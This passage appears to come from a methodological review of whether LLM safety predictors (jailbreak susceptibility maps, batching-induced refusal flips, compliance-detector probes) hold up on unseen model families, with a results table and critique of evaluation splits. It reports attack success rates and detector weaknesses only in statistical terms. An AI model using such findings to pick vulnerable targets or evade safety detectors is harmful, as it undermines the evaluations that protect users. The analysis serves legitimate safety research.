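The main result is an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 for finding the most susceptible quarter of models from 50 prompts, where guessing would give about 0.25. The predictor combines the new model's own failure rate on those prompts with a prediction from the models nearest to it on a map of behavior. With 50 prompts, the model's own failure rate gets 84% of the weight on average, so the score probably wouldn't fall much on a new provider. With one prompt, it gets only 17%, and the prediction depends mainly on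 the neighboring models.

The map adds most when there are few prompts. With five prompts, the neighbors alone gave an area of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the failure rate alone. Siblings in the training data could also inflate the score most when there are few prompts, so a random split is least informative where the method would save the most testing.

There is indirect evidence that the map captures more than which provider made a model. Helm and colleagues tuned defensive prompts on some models and reused them on others. For 30 models that had a defense available from the same provider, the defense from the nearest model on the map reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defense from the same provider. When an AI judge rather than a keyword list scored the attacks, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points.

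A correlation across models can also be mistaken for a prediction test. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied the effect of processing several prompts together in a batch, which causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a model's response. Across 15 small models, those whose outputs changed more often also switched between refusing and complying more often (correlation 0.91, 95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Dropping any single model left the correlation between 0.79 and 0.93.

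Kadadekar recommends output instability as a screening signal, but didn't fit a cutoff on some families and test it on others. Dropping one model at a time leaves others from the same family in the data. If the 15 models gave only as much evidence as five unrelated ones, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.99.

Some of the correlation is also built in, because a refusal can't turn into compliance unless the output changes. Scoring errors may inflate the correlation further. In a related test on three models, a manual review of 63 apparent changes in behavior found that 17 were real and the rest were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals counted as changes. The comparison of 15 models also relied on automated scoring, so a model that often rewords its answers could rank high on both measures without becoming any less safe.

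Cacioli held out only test questions. In each of 1,000 rounds, Cacioli used half of the 524 questions to classify the models' confidence signals as valid or invalid, and the other half to check the classification. The valid and invalid groups differed by a median of 1.77 standard deviations on the second half, so the classification is stable across questions. But all 20 models appear in both halves, and Cacioli states that the study doesn't establish that the screen works on new models.

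### Families of data

The lowest scores in this literature come from holding out a different kind of family. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits tools that check text against written rules, such as data protection law. The paper's own detector is a probe on a small Llama model. The probe averages the model's activations separately for compliant and non-compliant texts, then scores a new text by its position along the line between the two averages.

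The detector was tested on 11 datasets from two families of data, four about compliance with regulations and seven about harmful content. The language model was the same throughout, so the results show whether a probe works on a new kind of text, not whether it works on a new model family.

The average AUC was 0.849 when the training data included examples from the test dataset. Holding out one dataset at a time lowered the average to 0.728, which a simple classifier based on word counts matched. Holding out a whole family of data lowered it further, to 0.552 for a detector trained on compliance and tested on harmful content, and to 0.476 for the reverse.

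The detector's scores varied widely between datasets, although the second average suggests that it had no signal at all. It scored 0.784 on the largest compliance dataset, but 0.294 and 0.314 on the datasets about finance and law, where it mostly ranked compliant texts as worse than violations. Even in the milder test, with only one dataset held out, cutoffs carried over from the other datasets produced false-alarm rates of 77% to 94%.

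In a second experiment, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of cases in which one rule permits a scenario and another forbids it, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone is enough to determine the answer. The detector scored 0.501, no better than guessing. It seems to respond to general signs of wrongdoing instead of applying the rule, and those signs differ between a toxic message and bad financial advice.

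Sadhu and colleagues refitted the probe for each new language model, using ten new pairs of labeled examples. The refitted probes scored between 0.948 and 0.962 on nine models with three architectures. This is a good result for retraining, but it isn't evidence that a probe would work on a new model without it.

### Why the results differ

The table summarizes the main results. The scores are based on different measures, so they are comparable only within a row or between rows from the same study.

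| Study | What it predicts | Models and families | Held out | Score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | Riskier place for an attack | 13 models, 6 families | One set of tasks | 76.9% correct | 65% |
| Sakib and colleagues | Riskier place for an attack | 13 models, 6 families | One model family | 30.5% attack success | 37.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safe or unsafe response | 61 configurations, 5 families | Random fifth of results | AUC 0.939 | 0.894 |
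| Zhang and colleagues | Safe or unsafe response | 61 configurations, 5 families | One language | AUC 0.875 | 0.701 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safe or unsafe response | 61 configurations, 5 families | One model family | AUC 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Srivastava | Loss of text quality | 660 samples, 3 families | One model family | AUC 0.935 | 0.908 |
| Helm and colleagues | Most susceptible quarter | 79 models, providers not held out | Random 29 models | Precision-recall area 0.94 | 0.25 (guessing) |
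| Kadadekar | Changes in refusal under batching | 15 models | Nothing | Correlation 0.91 | None |
| Cacioli | Usable confidence signals | 20 models, 7 families | Half of the questions | Gap of 1.77 standard deviations | None |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Rule-breaking or harmful text | 1 model, 11 datasets | One dataset | AUC 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Rule-breaking or harmful text | 1 model, 11 datasets | One family of datasets | AUC 0.552 and 0.476 | 0.5 (guessing) |

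Much of the pattern depends on whether the predictor had any measurement of the new model. Sakib and colleagues' rule for new families had none, so it could only predict what was typical of other families. Zhang and colleagues' fitted model also had no way to estimate the new family's robustness. A few direct responses from the new model would provide that estimate, and Helm and colleagues tested a simpler version of item response theory that uses them. With five prompts, its error in predicting attack success was 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.108 when they combined it with their map and the direct failure rate. Those figures come from the random split, so the approach still needs a test on new providers.

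Yax and colleagues' method also measures the new model directly, which may be why it could predict benchmark scores for held-out families. But those scores measure ability, and a family's refusals may depend more on its developer's choices.

Predictions also transfer more easily when they concern something the families share. The wording of a harmful prompt is the same for every model, and prompts that make one family fail tend to make others fail, so looking up how other families responded to a prompt works without any knowledge of the new family. But a family's overall failure rate depends on how its developer trained it, which can't be inferred from the prompt.

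Measuring change from a model's own baseline removes some of the differences between families, much as Felsenstein's contrasts do for species. In Srivastava's study, both the outcome and the vocabulary baseline compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which may be why one feature did so well in all three families. A safety predictor for compressed models can use the same approach, because the original model is available for comparison. The approach fails if the same change has different causes, as happened with the models trained on human text.

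The remaining condition is that the signal means the same thing in the new group. Tsatsos's probes partly met this condition. Their ranking carried over to successor models that had inherited the base models' weights, but their cutoffs did not. In Sadhu and colleagues' audit, the new data had no such connection to the old, and the ranking reversed for two datasets.

All of these explanations rest on very few families. The three tests on unseen model families used three, five and six families, and in one of them a single choice about OpenAI's models produced the entire shortfall. With three families, the prediction interval formula given earlier multiplies the standard error by 12.7, so the score for a fourth family could fall almost anywhere, despite Srivastava's average of 0.935. These results are too few to show whether safety predictors generally work on new families.

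Helm and colleagues could run a much better test without any new queries. They already have responses from 79 models, so they could hold out one provider at a time and report the result for each number of prompts. The most informative comparison would be between the map, the held-out model's own failure rate and the average of the training models, using five prompts or fewer.
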